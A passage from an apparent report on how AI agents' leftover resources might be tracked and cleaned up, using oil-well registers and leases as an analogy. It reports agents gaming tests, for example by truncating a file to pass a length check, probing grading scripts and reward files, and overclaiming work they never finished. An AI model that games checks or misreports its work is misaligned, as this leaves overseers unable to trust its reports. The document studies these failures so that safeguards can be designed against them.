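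That leaves a wide range of workable weights, but only because the distance doesn't count the new database the user asked for. If the measure counted the database as another 20 changes, the careful agent would get 9.1 − 21λ, and refusing would score highest once λ passed 0.43. The developer would have to choose a weight between 0.23 and 0.43, and the right range would be different for the next task. The main objection to side-effect penalties is that they discourage useful work when the measure can't separate the requested result from the leftovers.

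Researchers worked on better measures before language-model agents were common. In 2018 Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed relative reachability, which penalizes an agent for making other states of the world harder to reach. For every possible state, it compares how easily the agent could get there from the current state and from the baseline, then averages the losses and ignores any gains. The penalty is large for breaking a vase, which the agent can't later restore, and close to zero for moving a chair, which it can put back.

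In 2019 Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed attainable utility preservation, which is based on goals instead of states. The developer picks some extra goals, which can be random. At each step, the method penalizes the agent for any increase or decrease in how well it could achieve those goals, compared with doing nothing at that step. Both methods reduced side effects in small grid worlds, and Turner and colleagues later applied theirs to SafeLife, a more complicated game.

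Neither method fits residual state very well. Relative reachability is meant for irreversible damage, and most leftovers are easy to reverse. One command can delete the bucket, so the agent receives almost no penalty for creating it. Attainable utility preservation handles credentials better, because a spare key increases what the agent can do. But it penalizes the agent for gaining the key and again for giving it up, so once the key exists, the agent minimizes its penalty by keeping it.

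The step-by-step comparison is meant to solve a different problem. If the baseline is a world where the agent never acted, the agent can reduce its penalty by undoing its own work. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt. After collecting the reward, the agent puts the vase back on the belt so that the vase breaks, as it would have without the agent.

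In cleanup, the developer wants the agent to undo all its changes except the result the user asked for. So a penalty on residual state should probably compare the environment at the end of the task with a copy that the agent never touched, and exempt that result. A developer can run such a copy in a sandbox, but this is much harder with a real cloud account, where other people are making changes at the same time.

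### What developers have tried with language models

No published experiment appears to have trained a language-model agent with a penalty for what it leaves behind and then measured whether it left less. Published training methods do penalize other things. *MAGE* penalizes invalid actions and length, and *MiMo-V2.6* adds penalties for badly formatted output and errors in tool calls. The case for training agents to clean up with a penalty therefore rests on results from other kinds of penalty, and those results are mixed.

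*RLNVR* (2025) reports that separate penalties for repetition, lack of diversity, empty answers and other faults backfired when its developers trained a language model to write text. Each penalty was small, mostly between 0.1 and 0.3 points, but together they outweighed positive rewards of 0.1 to 0.8. The model learned that echoing text it had already seen was the safest option. The developers cut the penalties by 60 to 75% and suggest keeping the maximum total below half of a typical positive reward. Separate cleanup penalties for every file, key and process an agent leaves behind could easily exceed that limit.

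*Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) found the opposite effect with a much smaller penalty. The researchers trained two agents from the same model with the same settings, but gave only one a penalty, weighted at one fortieth of the success reward. The penalized agent soon repeated itself less and explored more of its environment, and after the first 50 training steps it also succeeded more often. So a penalty doesn't have to make an agent timid. The experiment measured exploration and invalid actions, but it didn't measure what the agents left behind.

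In the database example, one fortieth of the success reward is 0.25 points, just enough to make cleanup worthwhile. The numbers are made up, so this is a coincidence, but it suggests that a cleanup penalty might not need to be large.

A penalty should also apply only to what remains when the agent finishes, so that the agent can make as many temporary copies as it needs. An agent penalized for everything it creates might skip the backup it should make before a risky step.

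### Telling agents to clean up

Deployers can act without waiting for developers by adding a sentence to the instructions, such as "Before you finish, remove anything you created that I didn't ask for, and list what you kept." This takes almost no effort, yet nobody seems to have published a comparison of the same tasks with and without it. *InfraBench* would be a good place to start because it already has cleanup checks.

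The cleanup instruction may fail on long tasks, where it matters most. *OSWORLD 2.0* reports that agents lose explicit constraints over hundreds of steps, even simple ones such as a required file format, and spend less than 7% of their effort on detecting and repairing their own mistakes. An instruction given at the start of a two-hour task may therefore have little influence by the end. The software around the agent could instead send the instruction as a separate message when the agent reports success. By then the agent may have lost the name of the bucket, so the software would need to supply a list of what the agent created.

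The wording matters too, because "Delete everything you created" would include the new database.

### Grading cleanup

If instructions aren't enough, developers can add cleanup checks to the score used in training. *InfraBench* shows how much a single check can affect a score. It weights each check at 1.1 minus its pass rate, so a check that nearly everyone passes counts for little more than 0.1, while the Pelican incident marker counts for almost 1.1. Eleven of the 18 configurations averaged 0.50 on Pelican, although strong attempts passed 14 of its 15 checks. They apparently lost half the score by missing the marker. Training on this score would therefore strongly reward an agent for clearing the marker.

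An agent trained to pass cleanup tests might learn to do only what those tests check. In *TESTJACK*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 4,487 attempts at coding tasks that had passed all of a benchmark's tests. For each attempt, one AI agent wrote new tests based on the task description and kept only those that a known correct solution passed. A second agent removed tests that demanded more than the description did. They found that 1,545 attempts (34.4%) broke a requirement the original tests had not covered.

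Many of these failures are probably oversights, but some are deliberate. In one task, a compressed file had to be smaller than another, and the official test compared only their lengths. The model passed the test by cutting off the end of the file, which made it unreadable.

An agent could easily use the same trick with cleanup. If the check counts the buckets in the firm's account, the agent can pass by moving its bucket to a different account. The firm would then be worse off, because the bucket would no longer appear on its bill.

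Some agents also try to inspect the checks used to grade them. Reviewers of the *InfraBench* logs flagged 27 of 16,511 commands as risky, and 22 of those were attempts to inspect the grading system. One configuration ran the grading script and read the files that held its reward, and another downloaded the published solution twice. This behavior was rare, but training would reward it whenever it worked.

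Changing the checks makes them harder to game. Yao and colleagues tested a cheaper version of their method. They closely audited a random sample of attempts, then ran the new tests on the rest. On three of their five benchmarks, this caught 72.4% of the failures that the full method found, at 15.4% of the cost. A developer could audit cleanup similarly, by picking training runs at random and comparing everything that existed before and after each run.

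This evidence comes from testing finished agents, and training may bring its own problems. Nobody knows whether an agent that learns to delete buckets would also learn to revoke keys. A developer could find out by training an agent to clean up some kinds of residual state and testing it on the others.

### Asking for a close-out report

The remaining option is to require agents to end each task with a report of what they created, removed and left in place. But agents often report things that aren't true, as Ash did when it said it had reset an email account.

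In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Dipta (2026) measured how often agents overclaim, which means reporting success on an unfinished task or claiming an action they never took. They tested 16 models, including newer ones such as Claude Fable 5.1, in a simulated set of nine apps, where the agents did things like send payments and change passwords. A program compared what each agent said with the final databases and the log of its actions, and flagged 27.4% of runs for overclaiming.

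Lia and Dipta then added four everyday hazards to the same tasks, such as a friend's email that contradicts the user, or an error message that leaves it unclear whether a payment went through. The share of runs with overclaiming rose to 61.4%. Because they added the hazards deliberately, that figure doesn't estimate how often agents overclaim in ordinary use, but agents also overclaimed in more than a quarter of the runs without added hazards.

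Like a restart, the ambiguous error can leave duplicates if the agent requests a bucket again without checking whether the first request worked. When the weaker models met an error like this in Lia and Dipta's tests, they failed about a third of the tasks they could otherwise do.

A close-out report is therefore weak proof that the agent has cleaned up, but somebody can check it against the host's own list of what exists. Training could reward agents for reports that match the list. But if a developer penalizes every leftover that an agent reports, the agent will learn to report fewer. An agent that leaves a storage bucket behind and reports it should score higher than one that leaves a bucket and says everything is clean, because the firm using the agent can delete the bucket in a minute if it knows the bucket is there.

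An agent's report can also include commitments, which no scan can find. An agent that emailed a promise to a supplier can list it, as long as the email is still in its context.

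## Recording what exists and who answers for it

The reliability of an agent's close-out report depends on the agent's memory and honesty. A record kept as the agent works, which the agent can't change, would depend much less on either. Oil-producing states have kept such records on wells for about a century, with mixed results.

### How a well register works

The details vary by state, but Texas is fairly typical. A company applies for a permit before it drills, so the record exists before the well does. The well receives a unique number, usually an API (American Petroleum Institute) number, with two digits for the state, three for the county and five for the well. The number stays the same when the well changes owners.

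The register also lists each well's operator, the company responsible for the well. Operators file production reports every month and an organization report every year. When a well changes hands, the old and new operators both sign a transfer form, and the state changes the name on the record.

These filings also show whether a well still has an operator. A long run of zeros in the production reports means the well is idle. If the organization report stops arriving too, the operator has probably gone, and the state eventually moves the well to its orphan list.

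The Railroad Commission of Texas tracked 435,063 wells in August 2025, according to its *2025 oilfield cleanup program annual report*. The number of inactive wells that did not comply with its rules rose to 22,604, from 19,090 a year earlier, so the problem is still growing even though Texas can measure it quite precisely.

### Where well records fail

Many wells are older than the agencies that keep their records. California and Oklahoma began regulating oil production in 1915, according to *A Deep Learning Based Framework to Identify Undocumented Orphaned Oil and Gas* (Ciulla, Santos and colleagues, 2024). By then, drillers had known about the oldest field in Los Angeles County for nearly 40 years. Other records have been lost, as Los Alamos National Laboratory notes. Where paper records survive, agencies usually pay people to transcribe them, which *Information Extraction from Historical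 Well Records Using A Large Language Model* (2024) describes as impractical for so many wells.

The official definition of an undocumented well includes both wells the regulator doesn't know about and wells it has some evidence of but still needs to check. As a result, estimates differ widely. *Locating Undocumented Wells Using Historical Oil and Gas Exploration Maps* (Iyer, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites an official figure of 61,049 undocumented wells in Oklahoma and a 2025 estimate of about 300,000 based on past oil production. The higher figure may be revised. *2026 IOGCC Orphan Well Update* (Wrotenbery and An, 2026), a presentation from the oil-producing states' joint commission, lists corrections as pending for a 2025 article on undocumented wells, apparently the one that published this estimate.

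Even a well whose location is known can be on one list of orphaned wells and missing from another. Each state writes its own laws on abandonment, and the definitions are often broad, according to USGS's *Methodology for Defining and Compiling Abandoned and Active Hydrocarbon Well Inventories* (2025). The federal government has two definitions. Under the 2021 cleanup law, a well is orphaned if its operator is missing or unable to plug it. The Bureau of Land Management also requires that the operator's bond be too small to cover the work. If a bankrupt company's bond is large enough, its well could therefore be an orphan under the law but not under the bureau's rule.

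A register can also leave out the information that matters most after an operator fails. GAO's *Bureau of Indian Affairs Could Improve Lease Management* (2024), an audit for Congress, examined oil leases on land that the federal government holds in trust for tribes or that tribes own under federal restrictions. Nobody knew how many abandoned wells were on this land, and the Bureau of Indian Affairs was still compiling an inventory.

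The bureau required companies to post bonds, but its data system required only a check box showing that a bond existed. Nine of the 16 offices GAO examined kept their own lists of bonds, in varying formats. Only one tracked how often it had claimed on them. The headquarters list of 400 nationwide bonds gave neither their amounts nor the leases they covered. In one Utah case, the bureau couldn't collect a $75,000 bond because it couldn't find the company that had issued it. The Interior Department accepted all of the audit's recommendations, so the records may have improved since.

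An agent register could easily repeat this mistake if it only records whether somebody is responsible. It needs to name the person, and someone has to check now and then that the person still works at the organization.

### What it takes to find a lost well

States rely mainly on complaints from landowners to decide which orphaned wells to deal with, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Researchers have begun to search more systematically. Ciulla and colleagues trained an image-recognition model to find well symbols on government topographic maps, then kept only the symbols more than 100 meters from any documented well. Iyer and colleagues did much the same with maps from 1922 and 1942 that geologists had drawn for oil exploration. Coleman, Peltz and colleagues, in *Testing Methodologies for Locating and Measuring Emissions from Orphaned Oil and Gas*, describe flying a drone over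 northwest Pennsylvania with a magnetometer, which can detect the steel casing that lines most wells.

| Search | Possible wells | Result of checks |
|---|---|---|
| Topographic maps, four counties in California and Oklahoma | 1,301 | Magnetometers found wells at 15 of 27 sites, and satellite images showed 29 |
| Oil exploration maps, Osage County, Oklahoma | 365 on the 1922 maps, 264 on the 1942 maps | Wells at 5 of 8 sites |
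| Drone magnetometer, 8 square miles of Pennsylvania | 257 | Crews could reach about 230 and found 36 documented wells, 33 undocumented ones and 22 that were probably buried |

Researchers found wells at roughly 40% to 60% of the sites they checked on the ground, although the Pennsylvania figure includes wells the state already knew about. The samples are small, and crews could check only places they could reach. In *How drones and other new technologies can help find hidden oil*, Peltz and Coleman (2026) expect drones to narrow the search but not to replace people on foot.

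Each method misses many wells. Fewer than 10% of the possible wells on any one set of Osage County maps also appeared on another. A magnetometer needs metal to detect, and drillers often pulled the casing out of spent wells to reuse it, particularly in wartime. This might explain why Iyer and colleagues found nothing at three sites. Price is less of an obstacle than it used to be. In *Locating Undocumented Orphaned Oil and Gas Wells with Smartphones*, Saneiyan and Mansourian (2023) located wells with an iPhone on a drone, a setup that cost about $2,000. It worked from 10 meters up but not from 20.

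The searches also suggest that official registers should be checked against other databases and that wells should carry labels. Four of the five wells that Iyer and colleagues confirmed were in a commercial database but not in the official one, so comparing the two lists would have found them without fieldwork. Three of the four sites had signs on the ground. Ciulla and colleagues found name plates at five of the six wells they confirmed in the same county. Some of these may belong to wells that the official database puts in the wrong place, and the plates would let someone correct the record.

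Dates matter too. The official database for Osage County has no drilling dates, so researchers can't tell whether a documented well near a symbol on an old map is the one the symbol marks or a newer one nearby. They have to assume it's the same well, so they miss some undocumented wells.

### A register for agents

An agent register can avoid most of these gaps if the entry comes first, as with a drilling permit. The software that connects the agent to the host can carry out the procedure, so that it doesn't depend on the agent remembering:

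1. Before creating anything, generate a random label and write an entry under it, marked "planned". Give the host and account, the purpose, the person responsible, today's date, an expiry date and how to remove the thing.
2. Ask the host to create the thing, with the label attached to it.
3. When the host confirms, add the host's own identifier to the entry and mark it "exists".
4. After removing the thing, ask the host whether it has gone, and only then mark the entry "removed".
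5. At the end of the task, and at regular intervals afterwards, compare the register with the host's inventory.
6. Send every mismatch and every expired entry to the person responsible, or to an administrator if there is no such person.

The register would have four entries for the database move. The employee who asked for the move is responsible for each, with a manager as backup.

| Thing | Where the label goes | Purpose | Expiry date | How to remove it |
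|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage bucket | In its name | Hold customer data during the move | A week after the move | Check that the new database is complete, then delete |
| Access key | On a separate account that the agent creates for the key | Let programs read the bucket | Day of the move | Revoke the key and delete the account |
| Nightly job | In a comment in the schedule | Copy new records during the move | Day of the move | Delete before the bucket |
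| Promise to the supplier | As a reference number in the email | Get a discount | End of the 12 months | Ask the supplier to release the firm |

With a weekly comparison, the employee would have received more than 30 reminders about the expired bucket in the eight months before the firm failed, and acting on any one of them would have been enough.

The order of the steps matters most when something goes wrong. Suppose the agent's software crashes just after it asks the host for a bucket. If the agent had left the entry until afterwards, the bucket would exist with no record, like an undocumented well. Because the agent wrote the entry first, the software finds it marked "planned" when it restarts, and searches the host for the bucket's label. If the bucket is there, the software completes the entry and carries on.

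If the bucket isn't there, the software should wait, then retry with the same label. The wait is needed because the first request may take effect late, like the delayed writes in Casheekar and Tangirala's replay. The retry can't create a duplicate, because the label is part of the bucket's name and two buckets can't share a name. That doesn't work for rented servers, whose names come from the host, but some hosts let the customer attach a token to a request and will ignore any repeat with the same token.

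If the software crashed after writing the entry but before sending the request, the entry describes something that never existed. An administrator can close the entry, as with a permit for a well that nobody drilled. Databases have long used the same order, called write-ahead logging, recording each change before making it so that they can recover from crashes.

Comparing the register with the host's inventory has five possible results:

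| Register | Host's inventory | Likely explanation | Closest match among wells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry with a current owner | Present | All is well, unless the entry has expired | Documented well with an operator |
| Entry with no current owner | Present | The person or firm has gone | Documented orphan |
| No entry | Present | Someone bypassed the procedure | Undocumented well |
| Entry marked "removed" | Present | The cleanup failed | Well that the state wrongly lists as plugged |
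| Entry marked "exists" | Absent | Someone deleted it or moved it elsewhere | Well with the wrong location on record |

A mismatch should prompt a question rather than automatic deletion, because many mismatches will be false alarms. Ciulla and colleagues had this problem when they searched maps for lost wells. About 98% of the symbols their model identified in tests were wells, but only 30% of the possible lost wells it flagged in Los Angeles County passed a check by eye. When the model mistook a roundabout for a well, there was usually no documented well nearby, so the roundabout was added to the list of possible lost wells.

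The same could happen with cloud accounts. Suppose a larger company has 10,000 resources in its accounts, of which 50 have no entry. If the comparison fails to match 1% of the others, perhaps because someone changed a label, it produces about 100 false alarms along with the 50 real ones. One person could check about 1,000 map symbols an hour with a program that displayed each one for a quick yes or no. Checking a storage bucket would take longer, because somebody has to find out what it is for.

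### Keeping the record out of the agent's hands

Casheekar and Tangirala propose a similar register, which they call an open-effects record, for researchers who test agents. The evaluator adds an entry whenever an agent starts an operation or creates a resource that could still matter after the test. Each entry lists the test run, the action that started the effect, the resource, the system that controls it, and a stable handle for looking it up, such as a job number. It also gives the effect's current status, how that status could still change, and whether another run could encounter the effect. Finally, it includes the most recent evidence from the system and how the researchers dealt with the effect in their analysis.

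The status field is particularly useful because it distinguishes "cancellation requested" from "cancelled". With this field, an entry for Ash's failed email reset would have stayed open until someone checked the mailbox.

The open-effects record has no fields for purpose, expiry date or the person responsible. A test hardly needs them because the evaluator is responsible for everything, but a company would have to add them. Casheekar and Tangirala illustrate the record with their replay and don't report trying it on live agents.

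They would have the software around the agent fill in most of the record, and the agent add its own reports. They warn that an empty record doesn't show that the agent left nothing behind, since an agent with an unrestricted command line can create things without using the tools that write entries. A deployer can reduce this risk by giving only the recording software the right to create things, so the agent has to go through it.

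*Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026), a paper from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, addresses who should be able to change the records. It also recommends recording every task that an agent starts, delegates to other agents or schedules for later, along with the permissions used for each. Delegated work is easy to overlook. If the agent in the database example asks a second agent to set up the nightly job, a list of the first agent's actions won't include the job. If the records are incomplete, an administrator who has to stop an agent may also have to interrupt unrelated work.

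Lu argues that agents must not be able to modify these records. A separate verifier should check what is still running and which permissions remain, using evidence that neither the agent nor the shutdown software can alter. The verifier can be simple, because checking whether a program is running is much easier than doing the agent's task. The paper is about testing and presents a design without an experiment, but the rule also makes sense in ordinary use. An agent that loses reward for leftovers has a reason to erase the records of them as well as the leftovers themselves. It should be able to add entries but not edit or delete them, so notes in its own files are not enough.

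### A named person for every agent

Companies have started to register the agents themselves. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID gives each agent an identity in the directory of the company using it, the database where that company manages employees' accounts. Each identity needs a sponsor, a person who answers for the agent's purpose and decides whether it still needs its access. If the sponsor leaves the company, the role passes to their manager.

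In February 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards for the US government, proposed a project on agent identity. In its concept paper, NIST asked how companies should identify agents, limit what they can do, and log their actions so that someone can trace each action to the person who authorized it. NIST focused mainly on existing login and permission standards, and it asked for comments but imposed no rules.

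Naming a sponsor solves only part of the problem. A directory of agents is like a list of drilling companies, which a state needs but can't use to find a well. In the database example, the directory would link the agent to the employee but might not mention the bucket. An administrator could delete the agent's identity, assume the job was finished, and leave the bucket behind. The sponsor's name therefore belongs on each entry in the register, not just on the agent.

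Agents themselves can also be left behind. *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports figures from Arrakis Security, which analyzed thousands of agents in its customers' systems over 12 weeks. About 76% of the agents that were switched on had not run in 60 days, and 44% had not run in 180 days. These unused agents still had their keys and connections. Tal Baron, Arrakis's chief executive, says nobody removes an unused agent "because in most companies nobody owns it".

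Arrakis is a security vendor, so it benefits if companies worry about this, and its customers may not be typical. The 180-day figure is a better guide than the 60-day figure, which includes agents that are supposed to run only once a quarter. Even if the true share is half the reported 180-day figure, more than a fifth of agents would have been idle for six months with their access intact.

Pogorelec reports that outsiders could start about a quarter of the dormant agents through a web address that didn't check who was making the request. Among all the agents, 19% used keys that never expired and were stored in the agents' own settings. A dormant agent that an organization is still responsible for is like an idle well, and it is easiest to deal with at this stage.

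### Who should keep the register

The agent is the worst choice, because it can lose its context and has the most opportunity to get the record wrong.

The deployer is best placed to keep the register while it is in business, because it knows the purpose of the task and who asked for it, and can bring together entries from several hosts. But a register on the deployer's own computers may vanish when the firm does, which is when someone else needs it. By contrast, a state keeps its well records after an operator goes bankrupt.

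The host already keeps an inventory for billing and will probably outlast any particular customer. But the deployer would have to tell the host what each item is for, and a full register would give the host a detailed account of its customers' business.

A public register makes sense for wells because other people need to know where they are. Iyer and colleagues found several wells in California's records that were discovered only when builders ran into them, and crews had to plug them before construction could go ahead. A storage bucket doesn't get in a neighbor's way like this. Agents can also create and delete things by the thousand, far faster than a public office could check entries. The Bureau of Indian Affairs' check box shows that public record-keeping can be poor even for things that stay in place for decades.

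It is probably best for the deployer to keep the full register and for the host to store the label, a contact and the expiry date from it with each item. If the deployer fails, a liquidator or the host can still see that a storage bucket, for example, was temporary. The contact may no longer answer, so somebody would still have to decide who pays for the cleanup and who may order it.

A register like this is attractive to thieves, so it should never contain a working key. Many services give each key an identifier separate from its secret part, and an administrator needs only the identifier to revoke the key. Even without secrets, a list of every bucket, what it holds and who looks after it would help an attacker choose a target and write a convincing email to the right person. The program that compares the register with the hosts has access to every account, so it should be able to list what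 exists but not read the contents.

Privacy is another reason to keep entries short. "Temporary copy of customer data" is enough to identify a bucket's purpose, and the entry doesn't need customers' names or the employee's whole conversation with the agent. A complete register also shows which employee asked for what and when, so a manager could use it to monitor staff. Deployers should limit who can read the register. They should also delete old entries some time after confirming that the resources they list are gone, so that the register doesn't become residual state itself.

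Software can write the register's entries at very little cost, so the main expense is the time people spend on mismatches. A small firm might therefore reasonably leave out a scratch file that disappears with its container, but it should register keys, customer data and anything that costs money every month.

### Promises in the sent folder

The promise to the supplier is the hardest thing to register. A cloud company lists buckets because it creates and charges for them, but an email company lists messages, and the message containing the 12-month order looks like thousands of others. If the agent never recorded the promise, comparing the register with the mailbox would reveal no mismatch. Whether the firm owes anything may also depend on the supplier's reply, or on a later phone call that left no written record.

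The deployer could have a program read each outgoing email and hold any that seem to contain a promise until the register has an entry for it. The program would probably be another language model, so it would miss some promises and delay some harmless messages. It would also read a lot of private mail.

Purchase order numbers may work better. Many companies already tell suppliers that they'll pay only invoices that include one. If the register issued these numbers, a supplier that received a promise without one would have reason to ask before relying on it. The supplier is well placed to check because it has the only other copy of the agreement. A missing number wouldn't settle whether the promise legally binds the firm.

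A firm can also periodically ask its suppliers for a list of open orders and compare it with the register, much as accountants compare suppliers' statements with their own books. This would catch the forgotten order if the firm already did business with that supplier, but not if the agent had found a new supplier.

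## Cleanup duties, deadlines and automatic expiry

With a good register, a firm can find the storage bucket its agent left behind and the person responsible for it. That person still has to delete the bucket, and without a deadline they can easily put it off. Oil companies have similarly put off cleaning up old wells for decades.

### How an idle well stays idle

States require operators to plug a well once its productive life is over, but it's hard to tell when that is, because prices rise and techniques such as horizontal drilling have brought some wells back into production after many years. Regulators don't want to make a company seal a well that could still produce, so they let it call the closure temporary, which postpones the duty to plug the well.

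This often leaves the decision with the party that has to pay. In Louisiana, an operator could keep a well idle by classing it as having "future utility", a term the state's rules didn't define. EDF (2023), an environmental group, objected to this in a letter to the state's regulator. By its count, almost 40% of Louisiana's 28,000 inactive wells had produced nothing for at least ten years.

Waiting is also cheap. Suppose plugging a well costs $50,000, keeping it idle costs $1,000 a year, and the company values a dollar next year at 90 cents today. Idling the well forever then costs $1,000 + $900 + $810 and so on, or $10,000 in total. The company saves $40,000 by never plugging the well, even if it has no plan to use it again. Plugging is cheaper only if idling costs more than $5,000 a year.

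State fees for idle wells tend to be much lower. In 2023 Louisiana was proposing $250 or $500 a year. California's fee rose the longer a well sat idle, but reached only $1,500 for wells idle for more than 20 years.

### Waiting for better prices, or avoiding the bill

Operators say they keep wells idle so they can restart them when conditions improve. Muehlenbachs (2015), in *A Dynamic Model of Cleanup*, tested this claim with data on 84,000 oil and gas wells in Alberta. The province set no limit on how long a well could stay idle, and some wells that had produced nothing for 60 years still counted as temporarily closed.

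Her data show what happened to idle wells in an average year between 2000 and 2007:

| Age of well | Oil wells restarted | Gas wells restarted | Oil wells closed for good | Gas wells closed for good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 years | 11.0% | 19.4% | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| 10 to 19 years | 5.6% | 6.6% | 2.2% | 1.9% |
| 30 to 39 years | 4.6% | 5.4% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| 50 to 59 years | 2.4% | 2.7% | 2.3% | 1.8% |

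These figures are yearly rates, but EDF's letter cites them as evidence that less than 4% of inactive wells are "ever" plugged and cleaned up. At 2% a year, about a third of a group of inactive wells would be permanently closed within 20 years if none restarted.

Low restart rates don't reveal the operators' motive, because they may have been waiting for a price that never came. Muehlenbachs therefore built a model of the decision. Each year the operator compares three options (produce, stay idle or close for good) and picks the one with the highest value:

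value of an option = this year's profit − cost of switching to it + 0.9 × expected value of the well next year

The profit from producing depends on the price of oil or gas, the well's age and how much is left underground. Data on the remaining oil and gas were the hardest to get, so she used official estimates for each underground pool. Without them, she couldn't have distinguished wells left idle because closure is expensive from wells that still held enough oil to be worth restarting. She then estimated the costs that best explained what operators had done. The model fitted well, predicting that 6.5% of idle oil wells would restart in a given year, compared with the 6.6% that did.

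Finally, she simulated 12 years under the conditions operators claimed to be waiting for, and under some changes in cost. The table shows how much the number of wells in each simulation differed from the number in a simulation without the change.

| Change | Producing oil wells | Producing gas wells | Idle oil wells | Idle gas wells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices 2.1 to 3.3 times as high | +19% | +6% | −12% | −7% |
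| Companies can extract all the oil and gas in the ground | +17% | +7% | −10% | −6% |
| Idling costs 25% more | +6% | +5% | −9% | −13% |
| Permanent closure costs 25% less | −17% | −18% | −20% | −20% |

Most of the idle wells stayed idle even with prices this high. Muehlenbachs concludes that operators mostly leave wells idle to avoid paying for closure, and that most temporarily closed wells never reopen.

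The model assumes that operators forecast prices and reserves much as she did, so it can't distinguish an operator avoiding the cleanup bill from one who is stubbornly optimistic. It also leaves out bankruptcy. That was reasonable for Alberta at the time because few wells there were orphaned, but it would be a serious omission in Texas.

The effects of the cost changes are useful for designing rules. Making it more expensive to leave wells idle pushed operators to decide what to do with them, so they restarted more wells and closed more. Making closure cheaper had a much larger effect, increasing the number of permanently closed wells by nearly half, but some of those wells would otherwise have produced.

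### Texas sets a deadline

Texas used to let operators indefinitely extend the deadline for plugging an idle well. In 2024 the state plugged 1,750 orphaned wells, but new ones appeared almost as fast and the total fell by only 73, according to the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025). By September 2026 the state had at least 12,000 orphaned wells, according to Nogueras Ramos's *Texas Railroad Commission to update inactive well rules* (2026).

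Under the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1150*, passed in 2025, an operator can no longer get a routine extension for a well that has been inactive for more than 15 years and that a company completed more than 25 years ago. This limit takes effect on September 1, 2027. The state can still allow more time if:

- the operator has a history of returning inactive wells to operation;
- the operator shows financial hardship, with a sworn statement certified by an accountant;
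- the operator commits to plugging or restarting the well by September 1, 2042, in a plan the state approves; or
- the operator posts a bond for the full cost of plugging, which stays with the well even if someone else buys it.

The bond is a sensible exception, because the money will be there whatever happens to the operator. The hardship exception is much riskier, because a company that can't afford to plug its wells now is the kind most likely to orphan them later, and the law sets no final date for these extensions. A well on an approved plan could still be unplugged in 2042, after 30 years without production. Nikki Morris, a geologist at Texas Christian University quoted by Nogueras Ramos, says operators can still keep wells inactive "for almost indefinitely".

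The law does stop operators from escaping the deadline by selling a well. An extension based on hardship or past performance doesn't pass to the new owner, and both companies must affirm that the sale of an inactive well was in good faith. Operators must also test older inactive wells every year and report the results.

Much depends on how strictly the state applies the exceptions. The Railroad Commission of Texas' *Proposed Rule Amendments* (2026) lists draft rules published in October 2026 and open for comment until November 20. The law requires final rules by the end of the year.

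### Checking that a well is plugged

A deadline is useful only if somebody can check that the work was done, and cement deep underground is hard to inspect afterwards. Regulators therefore rely on evidence gathered during the work. In Texas, the operator notifies the state before plugging so that an inspector can attend, and later files a record of where each cement plug is. Crews can confirm a plug's depth by lowering pipe until it rests on the cement.

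Alberta also issues a reclamation certificate once a company has restored the land. Until then, the company has to keep paying the landowner for the use of the site, which gives it a good reason to finish the work. Even after plugging a well, the company remains responsible for its condition, because plugs can fail.

Checking that a bucket has been deleted is far easier. The firm can query the host to see whether it still exists, and repeat the check a week later with almost no effort.

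### Leases

Software can also enforce a deadline without an inspector by using a lease, a right that ends at a set time unless its holder renews it. Cary Gray and David Cheriton introduced leases in a 1989 paper on shared files. Computers on a network kept local copies of files, and the server needed approval from the computers holding a copy before it changed the file. If one of them crashed, the server had to wait only until that computer's lease ran out, instead of possibly waiting forever.

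The same idea works for things an agent creates:

1. The host creates the bucket with an end date.
2. Anyone who still needs the bucket asks for more time before that date.
3. If nobody asks, the host removes the bucket when the date arrives.

A forgotten bucket therefore lasts at most about one more lease term, even if the agent has lost the bucket's name and the employee never knew about it. With a 30-day lease, the bucket in the database example would have disappeared about seven months before the firm failed.

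Shorter terms remove leftovers sooner but need more renewals. They also leave less time to repair a fault in the renewal system before it deletes things people are using. Suppose a company has 10,000 items and renews each one when half its term is left:

| Lease term | Longest a forgotten item lasts | Renewals per day | Shortest outage that could remove something in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 480,000 | 30 minutes |
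| 1 day | 1 day | 20,000 | 12 hours |
| 7 days | 7 days | 2,857 | 3.5 days |
| 30 days | 30 days | 667 | 15 days |

Software can handle 480,000 renewals a day, or about six a second. An outage is the bigger problem, since many companies would struggle to fix a broken system within half an hour on a Sunday night. If a person has to approve each renewal, even 667 a day is too many, so it would make more sense to renew a whole project at once.

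Automatic renewal can defeat the purpose, though. If the nightly job also renews the bucket's lease, the two will keep each other going forever. Oil regulators have met this trick too. EDF warned that under Louisiana's rules an operator could make an idle well count as active by producing a trivial amount on one day a month for three months. Texas sets a higher bar. A well that has been inactive for a year must produce at least five barrels of oil a month for three months, or one barrel a month for a year. (Gas wells have similar limits.)

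A lease on a bucket needs a similar test. Writing to the bucket shouldn't count as use, because the nightly job does that whether or not anyone needs the copies. Someone reading the data is better evidence of need, and a person confirming the bucket's purpose every few months is better still.

Leases also have to end in the right order. If an agent needs a key for cleanup, the key should stay valid until everything the agent has to clean up is gone. In the DN42 case, the agent's key was due to expire while its servers could go on running.

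When a lease ran out in Gray and Cheriton's system, a working computer could request a new one, but a deleted storage bucket may be gone for good. When the lease ends on anything that holds data, the host should first block access and wait, then delete the data only if nobody complains.

### Ownership links

Another approach is to tie each item to a parent, so that deleting the parent deletes everything that depends on it. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines, does this. Each item can carry a reference to its parent, and a background program removes items whose parents no longer exist. An item with several parents is kept until all of them are deleted. An administrator can also delete a parent but keep its dependents, an option Kubernetes calls "orphan".

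In the database example, the task would be the parent. The bucket, the access key and the nightly job would all belong to it, and closing the task would remove all three. The new database is the task's result, so the software has to transfer it to the firm first, or closing the task would delete it too.

Ownership links work well within one host, but a cloud company can't follow a link to an email account somewhere else. The links also depend on somebody closing the task. It therefore makes sense to put a lease on the task and link everything temporary to it, so that the firm has one lease to renew instead of three.

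Copies of data also need links to their source. Ding and colleagues argue that deletion of a record should extend to everything derived from it. If the bucket carried a link to the original customer database, a customer's request to erase her data could apply to both.

### Sagas

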